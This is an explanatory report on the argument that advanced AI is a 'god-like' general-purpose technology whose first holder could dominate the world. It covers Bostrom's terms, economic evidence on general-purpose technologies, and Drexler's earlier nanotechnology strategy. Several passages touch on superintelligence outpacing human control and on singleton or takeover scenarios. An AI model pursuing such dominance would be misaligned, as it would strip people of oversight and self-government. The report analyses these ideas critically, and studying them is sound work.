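# Advanced AI as a "God-Like" General-Purpose Technology: The Strategic Argument and Its Tests

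## What the claim says and how the argument runs

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that sufficiently advanced AI would differ in kind from earlier inventions. They expect it to be useful in every field, to achieve nearly anything the laws of physics permit, and to give whoever held it first the power to dominate everyone else. From the 1980s onwards, writers made much the same claim about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines would place molecules with atomic precision. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vocabulary most of the debate has adopted, names both technologies as breakthroughs, either of which could give a single agency a decisive lead.

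If the claim is right, the order in which countries and companies reach advanced AI may determine who governs the world, and governments have reason to treat AI research as a matter of survival. But the claim combines several different ones. Strong evidence that AI is useful everywhere, for example, may be no evidence that the first country or company to reach it could rule the world.

### From "we are as gods" to "God-like AI"

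No single person invented the comparison of technology with divine power. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Forget Ideology, Liberal Democracy’s Newest Threats Come From Technology and Bioscience* quotes the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who said in his 1967 BBC Reith Lectures that men had become like gods and that science offered "total mastery over our environment and over our destiny". A year later, the American writer Stewart Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people who wanted to run their own lives. According to Smithsonian Magazine, its first issue began, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it."

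Brand was writing about individual power, not world domination, for readers who wanted to know where to buy a windmill and how to keep bees. His statement of purpose, reprinted in Reason's *We Are as Gods and Might as Well Get Good at It*, contrasts the remote power of government and big business with a growing "intimate, personal power", by which he meant the individual's ability to educate himself and shape his own surroundings. Forty years later he changed the line. *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It* (Brand, 2009) explains that climate change had made getting good at it a necessity rather than an option, and that the remedy would require engineering on a planetary scale and "forms of governance we don't have yet".

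Three weeks after that, on 9 September 2009, the biologist E. O. Wilson shared a stage at Harvard with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered yes, if we are honest and smart. The trouble was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*. Wilson was talking about technology in general, held by the whole species. He was worried about a mismatch between what people can do and how they feel and govern themselves, not about rivalry over who gets the technology first.

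The phrase "God-like AI" became prominent in the AI debate in April 2023, when the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, whom Longreads introduces as an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report. Hogarth thought "AGI" failed to convey the scale of what AI companies were trying to build, so he used this phrase instead. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it, and he warned that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

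Brand and Wilson attribute the powers of gods to people, whereas Hogarth later attributes them to a machine that people may lose control of. In the strategic argument, one group of people has these powers and everyone else lacks them. A writer who switches between these claims can easily make one seem plausible because another is.

Some readers who shared Hogarth's worry found the term "God-like" sensational and thought it gave critics an easy target. Others defended it as shorthand for powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods. This defence still leaves the term rather vague, because traditional gods range from the omnipotent to those who can be defeated in war. Hogarth also reported a harsher criticism from the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The institute regarded talk of existentially dangerous AI as hype that companies use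 to attract attention and capital.

### Breadth, reach and supremacy

In this report, a technology is god-like if it works in every field (breadth), can achieve nearly anything physically possible (reach), and leaves nobody able to stop its holder (supremacy). Brand, Wilson, Hogarth and Bostrom do not separate these properties; the division is this report's own.

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. It lit homes, drove factory machinery, refined aluminium and carried telephone calls. But Britain, Germany and the United States electrified over roughly the same decades, and none could use electricity to dictate terms to the others.

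The atomic bomb was the opposite, enormously powerful but only as a weapon. One bomb could destroy a city, and for four years after 1945 only the United States had any, though people still argue over whether that monopoly could have brought supremacy. But the bomb had no use in farming, surgery or textile manufacturing.

Reach is harder to illustrate, because no technology has yet had it. The closest thing to a definition is "technological maturity", which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, explain as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Their examples include self-replicating spacecraft that settle distant parts of the universe, and human lifespans that ageing no longer limits. They also call superintelligent AI "an extremely general-purpose technological advance", which is a claim of breadth, and expect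 its research to speed the approach to maturity. Neither statement implies supremacy. If ten countries reached technological maturity in the same year, each could do almost anything that physics allows but might be unable to overpower the other nine. Conversely, a country that could reliably disable every rival's weapons might dominate the world without being able to cure the common cold.

### The vocabulary

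Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though writers draw the line in different places. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which shaped much of the later discussion, describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Narrow systems, by contrast, have only a small range of abilities. The book also reports surveys about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition is stricter than the one for AGI in one respect, since many professions involve manual work, and looser in another, since it compares the machine with a typical human rather than a capable one.

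Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. AGI and superintelligence are therefore different thresholds, and the time between them is uncertain. In the combined sample of Bostrom's surveys, now more than a decade old, experts gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty years. Bostrom cautioned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He guessed that superintelligence would follow sooner than the respondents expected.

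One reason to expect a short interval is the intelligence explosion, an idea Bostrom traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The term now means rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

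A few definitions of superintelligence contain part of the argument. Bostrom and colleagues define machine superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities *and* can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances across a very wide range of sectors, much faster than people are used to. On that definition, an AI that outthought every scientist alive but had to wait years for experimental results might not count as superintelligent. They are open about this, and they assume that such a system arrives and explore the consequences. A writer who borrows the definition without that caveat assumes that intelligence yields technology before giving any reason to believe it.

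Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter on the subject led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant defined the term as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for that end. Money, territory, allies and surprise also count, so the same AI system might be enough for a great power to achieve world domination but not for a small firm.

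The advantage also depends on what rivals have, so no level of AI capability is decisive in itself. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A system better than every human at everything gives its holder no decisive advantage if three competitors run equally good systems, while a more modest system might suffice against opponents who have nothing comparable and no time to respond. EA Forum adds that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them. A state that can wreck its enemy but cannot stop the enemy from doing the same in return does not dominate it.

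A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread everywhere and people enforced it on one another. A world government limited to Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

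Writers sometimes confuse these last two terms, although an advantage is something one party has and a singleton is a way the whole world is organised. Bostrom links them by supposing that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent others from catching up. But either can occur without the other. A holder might not use its advantage before rivals caught up, so no singleton would form. A singleton could also form without conquest, if countries merged their institutions to stop arms races or came to share the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. AI played no part in that trend, so his forecast gives little support to the idea that the first developer of advanced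 AI will rule.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Writers seldom set the strategic argument out in full. Assembled from its usual parts, it has five premises and a recommendation.

1. AI is general. The same family of systems can do useful work in nearly every field, including science and engineering.
2. Superior intelligence yields vastly superior technology. A system that thinks much better than people will invent things that people could not have invented, or not for a very long time.
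3. An early lead widens. Whoever is ahead can use AI to improve AI, and so pulls further away from rivals.
4. The lead converts into economic or military dominance. Better AI becomes greater wealth or force, on a scale that rivals cannot resist.
5. Few people control it. The power goes to a government, a company or a handful of individuals within one of them.
6. Therefore states should act now, before the lead is beyond recovery.

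Premise 1 is about breadth, and premise 2 is about reach. The case for supremacy depends on premises 3 and 4 together, and premise 5 determines who would hold that supremacy.

The intuition behind premise 2 comes from natural history. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance on Earth to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable, and suggests that brain power is the main limit on the pace of civilisation. Oxford University Press's summary of the book adds that human intelligence produced bulldozers and knives, which outdo any animal's body, and that machines surpassing us as we surpass animals could become as powerful relative to us as we are to them. The comparison links intelligence to tools and tools to power, so it covers premises 2 and 4. It does not cover premise 3, because no other animal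 was developing comparable intelligence a few months behind humans.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Someone who finds every premise fairly convincing may therefore still have good reason to doubt the argument as a whole. That doubt doesn't defeat the recommendation, because a one-in-three chance of a rival dominating the world would be ample reason for a government to do something.

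People doubt some of the premises more than others. When Bostrom and colleagues wrote, it was already "a widely shared belief" that AI is general-purpose in the ordinary economic sense, although economists have criteria for the term and still argue over how well AI meets them. On premise 2, people disagree mainly about how much thought alone can achieve before progress has to wait for experiments, materials and machines.

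Premises 3 and 4 are the most disputed. KatjaGrace asked her reading group why reinvested intelligence should produce a sudden explosion when reinvested money produces steady growth. One participant, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He also doubted that economic success readily turns into domination. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions.

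Premise 5 is also a separate claim, because a whole country could gain dominance without any small group inside it doing so. In Bostrom's note, the party with the decisive technology may be a state, an elite group or an individual, and these are very different political predictions.

The recommendation in step 6 does not follow from the other five steps alone, because it also depends on what a state values and which actions would work. People who accept most of the premises have recommended opposite policies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that democracies must therefore stay ahead of China. Hogarth, who was equally impressed by the technology's power, wanted governments to slow the race down and move the most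 dangerous research into an international institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

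## What makes a technology general-purpose, and whether AI qualifies

The strategic argument starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists check such claims against three criteria: wide use, continuing improvement, and further invention by users. These criteria go back to *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995) by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The usual examples are steam power, electricity, and the computer.

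An invention can be widely used without being general-purpose, though people often check only for wide use. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) treats the light bulb as falling short, even though nearly all human work needs light and few inventions have been useful to more people. As workplaces gradually installed bulbs, workers saw better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour rose. Once every workplace had them, bulbs could raise output per hour little further. The paper's example of a technology that did qualify is the dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical power into electricity. Engineers kept making electric power cheaper and better, and its users kept inventing new uses for it.

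### How a technology and its users improve each other

A general-purpose technology repeatedly increases what an economy can produce, while most inventions do so only once. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) explain in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that the increases recur because each advance by the technology's makers prompts inventions among its users, which prompt further advances by the makers.

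Electricity followed this cycle for decades. Its early customers wanted it mainly for street lighting and street railways. Demand for lighting led companies to build central power stations, and larger stations with longer transmission lines made power cheaper. Cheap power gave manufacturers a reason to buy motors, and motors allowed engineers to design new kinds of factory. Other firms invented washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. Buyers of these appliances used more electricity, which made even larger stations worth building.

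A better motor raises the return on research by people who don't make motors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this relationship "innovational complementarities". It also means that the motor's inventor can't deliver most of the benefit alone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

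### Forty years from power station to productivity boom

The gains depend on what users invent, so they can arrive long after the technology does. By the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity growth was disappointing despite advances in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth economics, joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of electricity to explain the puzzle.

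Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet a close observer of business in 1900 would have found few signs that electricity had made it more efficient, according to History News Network's retelling of David's argument. Only 3% of homes had electric lighting by then, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*.

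The explanation lies in factory design. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and fitted the flow of work to the machinery. At first many of them added electric motors without changing this layout. They used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shaft that drove several related machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order in which materials moved. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

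David and Wright blame much of the delay on the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until the years around the First World War. It supplied just over 50% of factory power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

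Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress later closed it off by law. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and David and Wright think these changes and the new factories reinforced each other.

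One case also cannot settle how long such delays last. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electrification spread more broadly than information technology, and that productivity slowed more in the computer era. According to the International Monetary Fund's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), the sectors that used steam were at first too small a part of the British economy to raise its overall productivity much.

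### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may be an error of measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the way economists calculate total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in measured inputs cannot explain:

g_A = g_Y − s_K·g_K − s_N·g_N

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K and g_N are the growth of capital and labour, and s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid to each. The remainder, g_A, counts as improved efficiency.

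Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 a year. Without buying equipment or hiring anyone, it shifts 5% of its effort from production to training staff and redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 95. Since the inputs have not changed, the formula records a 5% fall in productivity, although the firm has also built something valuable that statisticians don't count. A few years later, the project is complete, everyone has returned to production, and the firm produces 110. The formula now records the whole gain over the original 100 as improved efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

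Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a firm buys a million dollars' worth of computers and its market value rises by three million, they attribute most of the difference to training, software and reorganisation that the accounts leave out. After this correction, they estimate that the level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the correction came from software. As of 2018, the effects of AI were "small but growing".

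The method assumes that investors value firms correctly. In a stock-market bubble, it would wrongly attribute inflated share prices to investments such as staff training. A more serious problem with applying the J-curve to AI is that weak productivity figures would be expected today whether or not a boom was coming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the rival explanation that optimism about current technology is unfounded. The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI because of disappointing early statistics, but those statistics are not evidence in AI's favour.

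### How researchers measure generality

Economists have usually identified general-purpose technologies in retrospect. Many have counted how often later patents cite an earlier one, and in how many fields. Citations take about a decade to accumulate, and one study of electricity in the 1920s used citations from 1976 to 2002. Patents also record invention rather than use, and different citation measures can produce contradictory results.

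Goldfarb and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in job advertisements, reasoning that firms must hire people before they can do much with a new technology. They searched 202 million online postings in the United States, dated between January 2010 and October 2019, for 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging. They devised four measures to match the three criteria.

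They measured wide use by how evenly each technology's job postings were spread across industries, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for a perfectly even spread to 1 when a single industry has every posting. For continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that mentioned the technology and calculated the share of its postings that were research jobs. They measured innovation among users with the Gini coefficient for research jobs alone, since a technology that prompts invention across the economy should have researchers in many industries, not only in the one that makes it.

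Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, appeared so often alongside five other data technologies, such as data mining, that the researchers used it to represent the group. That left 16 technologies to rank. The table shows the 2019 ranks of seven of them, with 1 the highest.

| Technology | Spread across industries | Number of research jobs | Research share of jobs | Spread of research jobs |
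|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Telecommunications | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 3D printing | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Blockchain | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Nanotechnology | 14 | 12 | 2 | 13 |

Only machine learning came near the top on every measure. Its job postings rose from 7,255 in 2010 to 152,002 in 2019, and the Gini coefficient for its research jobs fell from 0.86 to 0.60. Nanotechnology had a high proportion of research jobs but only 1,081 postings in all, and few industries offered them. In these advertisements, the term means today's nanoscale science rather than molecular nanotechnology. Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that machine learning and related technologies were relatively likely to be general-purpose, and that claims for 3D printing, nanotechnology and blockchain looked doubtful at that stage.

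The word "relatively" matters because the study ranks technologies against each other and sets no threshold for calling one general-purpose. Job advertisements don't always lead to hires, and a researcher who uses machine learning may do nothing to improve it. The method can also miss a technology in its infancy. Machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, so quantum computing's low position in 2019 is weak evidence about its future. However, the rankings correlated with measures based on patents, and most of them helped to predict the number of patents five years later, which is some evidence that they reflect real differences between the technologies.

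### What generative AI has added

The job postings end three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* extends the assessment to generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other material. Baily and colleagues examined adoption, related inventions and progress in the technology, with case studies from finance, health care, information and electricity generation. They found substantial evidence that generative AI meets all three criteria, but thought it was too early to say whether it would raise productivity growth across the economy, since it might be no more important than earlier advances in computing. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also states that AI meets the criteria, and predicts that its indirect effects will be larger than its immediate gains, but asserts this without measuring it.

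Continuing improvement is the easiest criterion to grant. Baily and colleagues note that researchers have had to devise harder and harder tests as AI has matched people on one task after another. To assess breadth, some researchers estimate which kinds of work AI could help with. *Working with AI* (2025), whose authors all worked at Microsoft at the time, does this by occupation. Such estimates describe possible uses, and a technology can be useful for a job for years before anyone doing that job relies on it.

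The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. These figures aren't comparable with those for the electric motor, though AI's spread looks faster. The motor's figure is its share of all factory power, whereas a firm may count as an AI user whether AI runs its warehouse or drafts a few of its letters.

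Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%.

Software is a good place to look for the missing step because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Making software that people want also requires choosing what to build, checking that it works and persuading others to use it, and a tool that speeds up coding may not speed up those tasks.

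The signs of innovation among users are better. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers with generative AI experimented more with unfamiliar libraries (packages of ready-made code) and combined them in new ways. This is the kind of invention Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind, at least within one industry. The study places AI near the start of its spread through the economy and presents an optimistic view of future productivity gains.

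### Is the category too loose?

The economic historian Alexander Field objected in 2008 that the category is too loose to explain much. The range of technologies proposed for it gives his objection some support. Baily and colleagues reproduce 16 examples, adapted from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, which begin with the domestication of plants and include writing, the three-masted sailing ship, the factory system and lean production. An earlier list by the same three economists included lasers, and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg proposed chemical engineering. David and Wright used the concept themselves but feared that it "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suspected that some entries were parts of others.

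The classification also depends on where economists draw a technology's boundaries. Goldfarb and colleagues had good reasons to treat machine learning and five related technologies as one candidate, but an economist who can widen or narrow those boundaries at will can make almost anything qualify. Economists also risk circular reasoning. If they call electricity general-purpose because productivity rose after factories adopted it, they cannot then explain the rise with that label.

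Field's objection weakens the label "general-purpose" more than the evidence for it. Researchers don't have to decide whether AI belongs on a list of general-purpose technologies with the waterwheel before investigating how many industries use it, whether it is still improving and what its users have invented. On present evidence, the first premise holds up well in this ordinary sense. But calling AI general-purpose adds nothing to those findings, and it certainly doesn't show that AI is a different kind of thing from electricity.

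### AI as a method of invention

The best economic case that AI goes beyond electricity is that it may also be a method of invention, economists' term for an invention that makes research itself more efficient. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern discussed this possibility for machine learning in 2019. Baily and colleagues give the compound microscope as an example and say such a tool can help by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation.

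The difference shows up in growth rates. Take an economy whose productivity grows by 1.5% a year. An invention like the light bulb, if it raised output per hour by 2% over ten years, would lift growth to about 1.7% for that decade and then leave it at 1.5% again. Suppose instead that a method of invention made research so much more efficient that growth rose to 1.8% and stayed there. After fifty years the economy would be about 16% more productive than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening. (The numbers are invented, but the contrast is the one that Baily and colleagues draw.)

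A technology can be a method of invention without being general-purpose. CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, had the highest proportion of research jobs in the job-postings study, at 71%, but ranked fifteenth of sixteen for its spread across industries. Machine learning was both widespread across industries and used in research. Between 2010 and 2019, its postings increased about twentyfold, while the proportion for research stayed near 13%. Goldfarb and colleagues warned that many of those researchers might be using machine learning without improving it. That possibility makes the figure weaker evidence that machine learning keeps improving, but we would expect researchers to use a method of invention to discover other things.

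Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI is a method of invention, and the IMF considers this likely. It is far less clear how much generative AI will speed up research. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that many constraints on innovation come from how people think and deal with one another. It traces these constraints through idea generation, testing, customer research and the spread of new products. Generative AI can ease some of them and make others worse. For instance, a team that can generate a thousand product ideas in an afternoon still has to find the good ones.

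Showing that AI is a method of invention would not be enough to show that its owners could achieve nearly anything physically possible. The compound microscope was also a method of invention, and nobody thinks it gave its owners that power. For AI to do so, it would have to accelerate research enormously, in almost every field, and keep doing so as the problems get harder.

### Speed, exclusivity and dominance

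The definition of a general-purpose technology does not specify how fast the technology must change an economy. The historical cases suggest decades, but the delay came from the work people had to do to use the technology, such as redesigning factories, retraining staff and writing software. AI might do some of that work itself, unlike the dynamo. Even so, it would not make a serviceable factory worth scrapping any sooner unless the replacement became much cheaper or much better. The forty years that electricity took are therefore a poor forecast for AI, but they do show that a technology's benefits can arrive long after its invention.

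The definition also gives no reason to expect one owner to keep the gains. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that when a technology has uses in many industries, its inventors find it relatively difficult to capture most of the value, and much of the profit often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets. Some inventors don't try to keep the gains to themselves. Henry Ford openly promoted the logic and engineering of his assembly line, and other manufacturers copied it widely during the 1920s. The feedback between makers and users depends on users having the technology, so a developer that kept AI to itself would give up much of what made earlier general-purpose technologies valuable.

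Supporters of the strategic argument answer that a sufficiently capable AI could take the place of the outside users, inventing the new factory and the new refrigerator for a single owner. That owner would then lose much less by keeping the technology secret. But this assumes the AI can do the inventive work of a whole economy, and a technology can pass all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's tests without being nearly that capable.

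Classifying a technology as general-purpose does not show whether it will help one country dominate others. The category includes the three-masted ship, which carried European fleets to other continents, but also lean production, a manufacturing method. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding connects general-purpose technologies with national power, but he argues that the advantage goes to countries that spread them widely through their economies, not necessarily to the country that invents them first.

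## Molecular nanotechnology and the first version of the argument

In the 1980s and 1990s, a few writers developed the strategic argument about molecular nanotechnology. The founding text, Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), already included AI as the automated engineer that would design the new machines. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud accepted much of Drexler's account of the technology but doubted that one side would get far enough ahead to impose its will. He added that AI might cause the same trouble without nanotechnology.

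### Assemblers and automated engineers

Drexler, an American engineer, began with the idea that coal differs from diamond, and a tumour from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged. Manufacturers had always handled atoms in bulk, without controlling them individually, whether chipping flint or etching silicon. He proposed to replace their methods with assemblers, molecular machines with arms small enough to hold individual molecules. An assembler would follow a program to bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, building its product a few atoms at a time.

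He pointed to living cells as evidence that such machines are possible. Ribosomes join amino acids in the order specified by strands of RNA, and some bacteria swim with a reversible rotary motor. Drexler expected engineers to start by designing proteins to use as parts for crude assemblers, which would then build better assemblers. Biochemists in 1986 couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold into its working shape, and some had given up hope of designing new proteins soon. Drexler thought they were confusing the problem of predicting how natural proteins fold with the problem of designing new ones. Evolution doesn't specifically favor proteins whose folding is easy to predict, but engineers can choose to design only those.

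Assemblers would have been able to make an extraordinary range of products, since every product consists of atoms. Drexler's examples include rocket engines, computers, houses and machines that repair human cells. But he conceded, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

Drexler also expected machines to take over design work. He separated "technical AI", which would deal with the physical world, from "social AI", which would deal with people, and thought the technical kind would matter more in a technology race. His main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that tried out designs and revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat gave it the two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game and ran it overnight to evolve fleets in simulated battles. The fleets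 won the American national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the result.

Drexler extrapolated a long way from this modest start. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses, so he imagined a brain-like machine that thought a million times faster than a person. It would do an engineer's work for a year, about 10 million seconds at eight hours a day, in ten seconds. It would be the size of a coffee mug and draw fifteen megawatts. Once such machines did the designing and assemblers did the building, he expected many fields to leap to the limits set by natural law. He also warned that technical AI could give one side "a sudden, massive lead".

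### Sixty-eight billion copies in ten hours

A machine that places one molecule at a time sounds useless for making a rocket. Drexler's solution was for the machines to make more of themselves first. Suppose a replicator, meaning an assembler equipped to copy itself, contains a billion atoms and can place a million atoms a second. It finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Two machines then make two more, four make another four, and after t seconds the number is

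N = 2^(t/1,000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings of 1,000 seconds each, and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736. If the copies could not copy themselves, the original machine would have made only 36 copies in the same time.

A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so the whole population of 68 billion would weigh 1.4 milligrams, much less than a grain of rice. But 30 more doublings, over another eight hours and twenty minutes, would bring it to about a tonne and a half, and some 38 hours after the start it would outweigh the Earth. As Drexler acknowledged, it would run out of ingredients first.

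Heat would become a problem sooner. Suppose that attaching each atom releases one electronvolt of energy, a typical amount for a chemical reaction. Copying a kilogram of replicators in 1,000 seconds would then give off about 8 kilowatts, as much as four electric heaters. Copying a million tonnes in the same time would need 8 terawatts, roughly two-fifths of all the power humanity uses. The doubling time would lengthen well before that unless someone kept expanding the energy supply and cooling.

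Errors could stop the process almost entirely. Suppose that one misplaced atom ruins a copy and the machine misplaces one atom in a billion. About 37% of the copies would work, so the population would grow by a factor of 1.37 in each generation instead of 2. After 36 generations there would be about 79,000 working replicators rather than 68 billion. If the machine misplaced one atom in a hundred million, fewer than one copy in 20,000 would work, and the population would hardly grow.

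Engineers might design replicators that tolerate misplaced atoms, and bacteria can copy themselves in about twenty minutes, so a copying time of 1,000 seconds is not absurd. The calculation is correct if the replicator is reliable and has unlimited power, cooling and ready-made ingredients. The formula leaves out these conditions, and meeting each one is a separate research problem.

### Why Drexler wanted the democracies to lead

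Drexler described two dangers in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". Replicators could escape by accident and consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo". A state could also use assemblers deliberately, to multiply its weapons in days without recruiting more workers. An aggressor with both assemblers and AI could subdue or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis".

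In the next chapter, "Strategies and Survival", Drexler considers the possible responses and rejects most of them. If scientists in one country gave up the research, others would take the lead, perhaps in a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would be very hard to define or verify. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large plants, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps with no natural place to stop. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering nuclear-armed states and then trusting the conqueror. A secret crash programme would leak, and the Soviet Union might launch a preventive attack while it still could. Drexler also rejects a balance of power, since with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

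That left leadership by the democracies, which Drexler thought were ahead in software and biotechnology. He argued that they should keep a large enough lead to proceed cautiously, and use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that could not start a war. One example was a system in orbit that would fire only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side had launched them, and would not take daily orders from any country's generals. Against hostile replicators, he imagined nanomachines that worked like white blood cells.

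Meanwhile the leaders would share most of the benefits of assemblers with other countries, so that those countries had less reason to develop their own. They would hand out "limited assemblers", which could make houses or cars but not weapons or unlimited copies of themselves. Researchers would use sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would incinerate their contents if anyone tried to break in. The leaders might also destroy the records of how they had made the first assemblers. Drexler saw these measures as a way to gain time, since he expected others to develop assemblers eventually.

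The Soviet leadership might not have accepted this plan. Drexler wanted the institutions in charge to be as open as possible and to offer the Soviets a role. If the democracies threatened no government's control of its own territory, he wrote, their opponents would "presumably see no advantage in attacking". His plan depends heavily on that assumption. He also expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and to use it to stop opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. A Soviet planner who read both chapters would have seen that Drexler promised restraint but expected to keep the Soviets permanently inferior. In Bostrom's later vocabulary, Drexler wanted the democracies to win a decisive strategic advantage and use it gently, with the active shields as the beginnings of a singleton.

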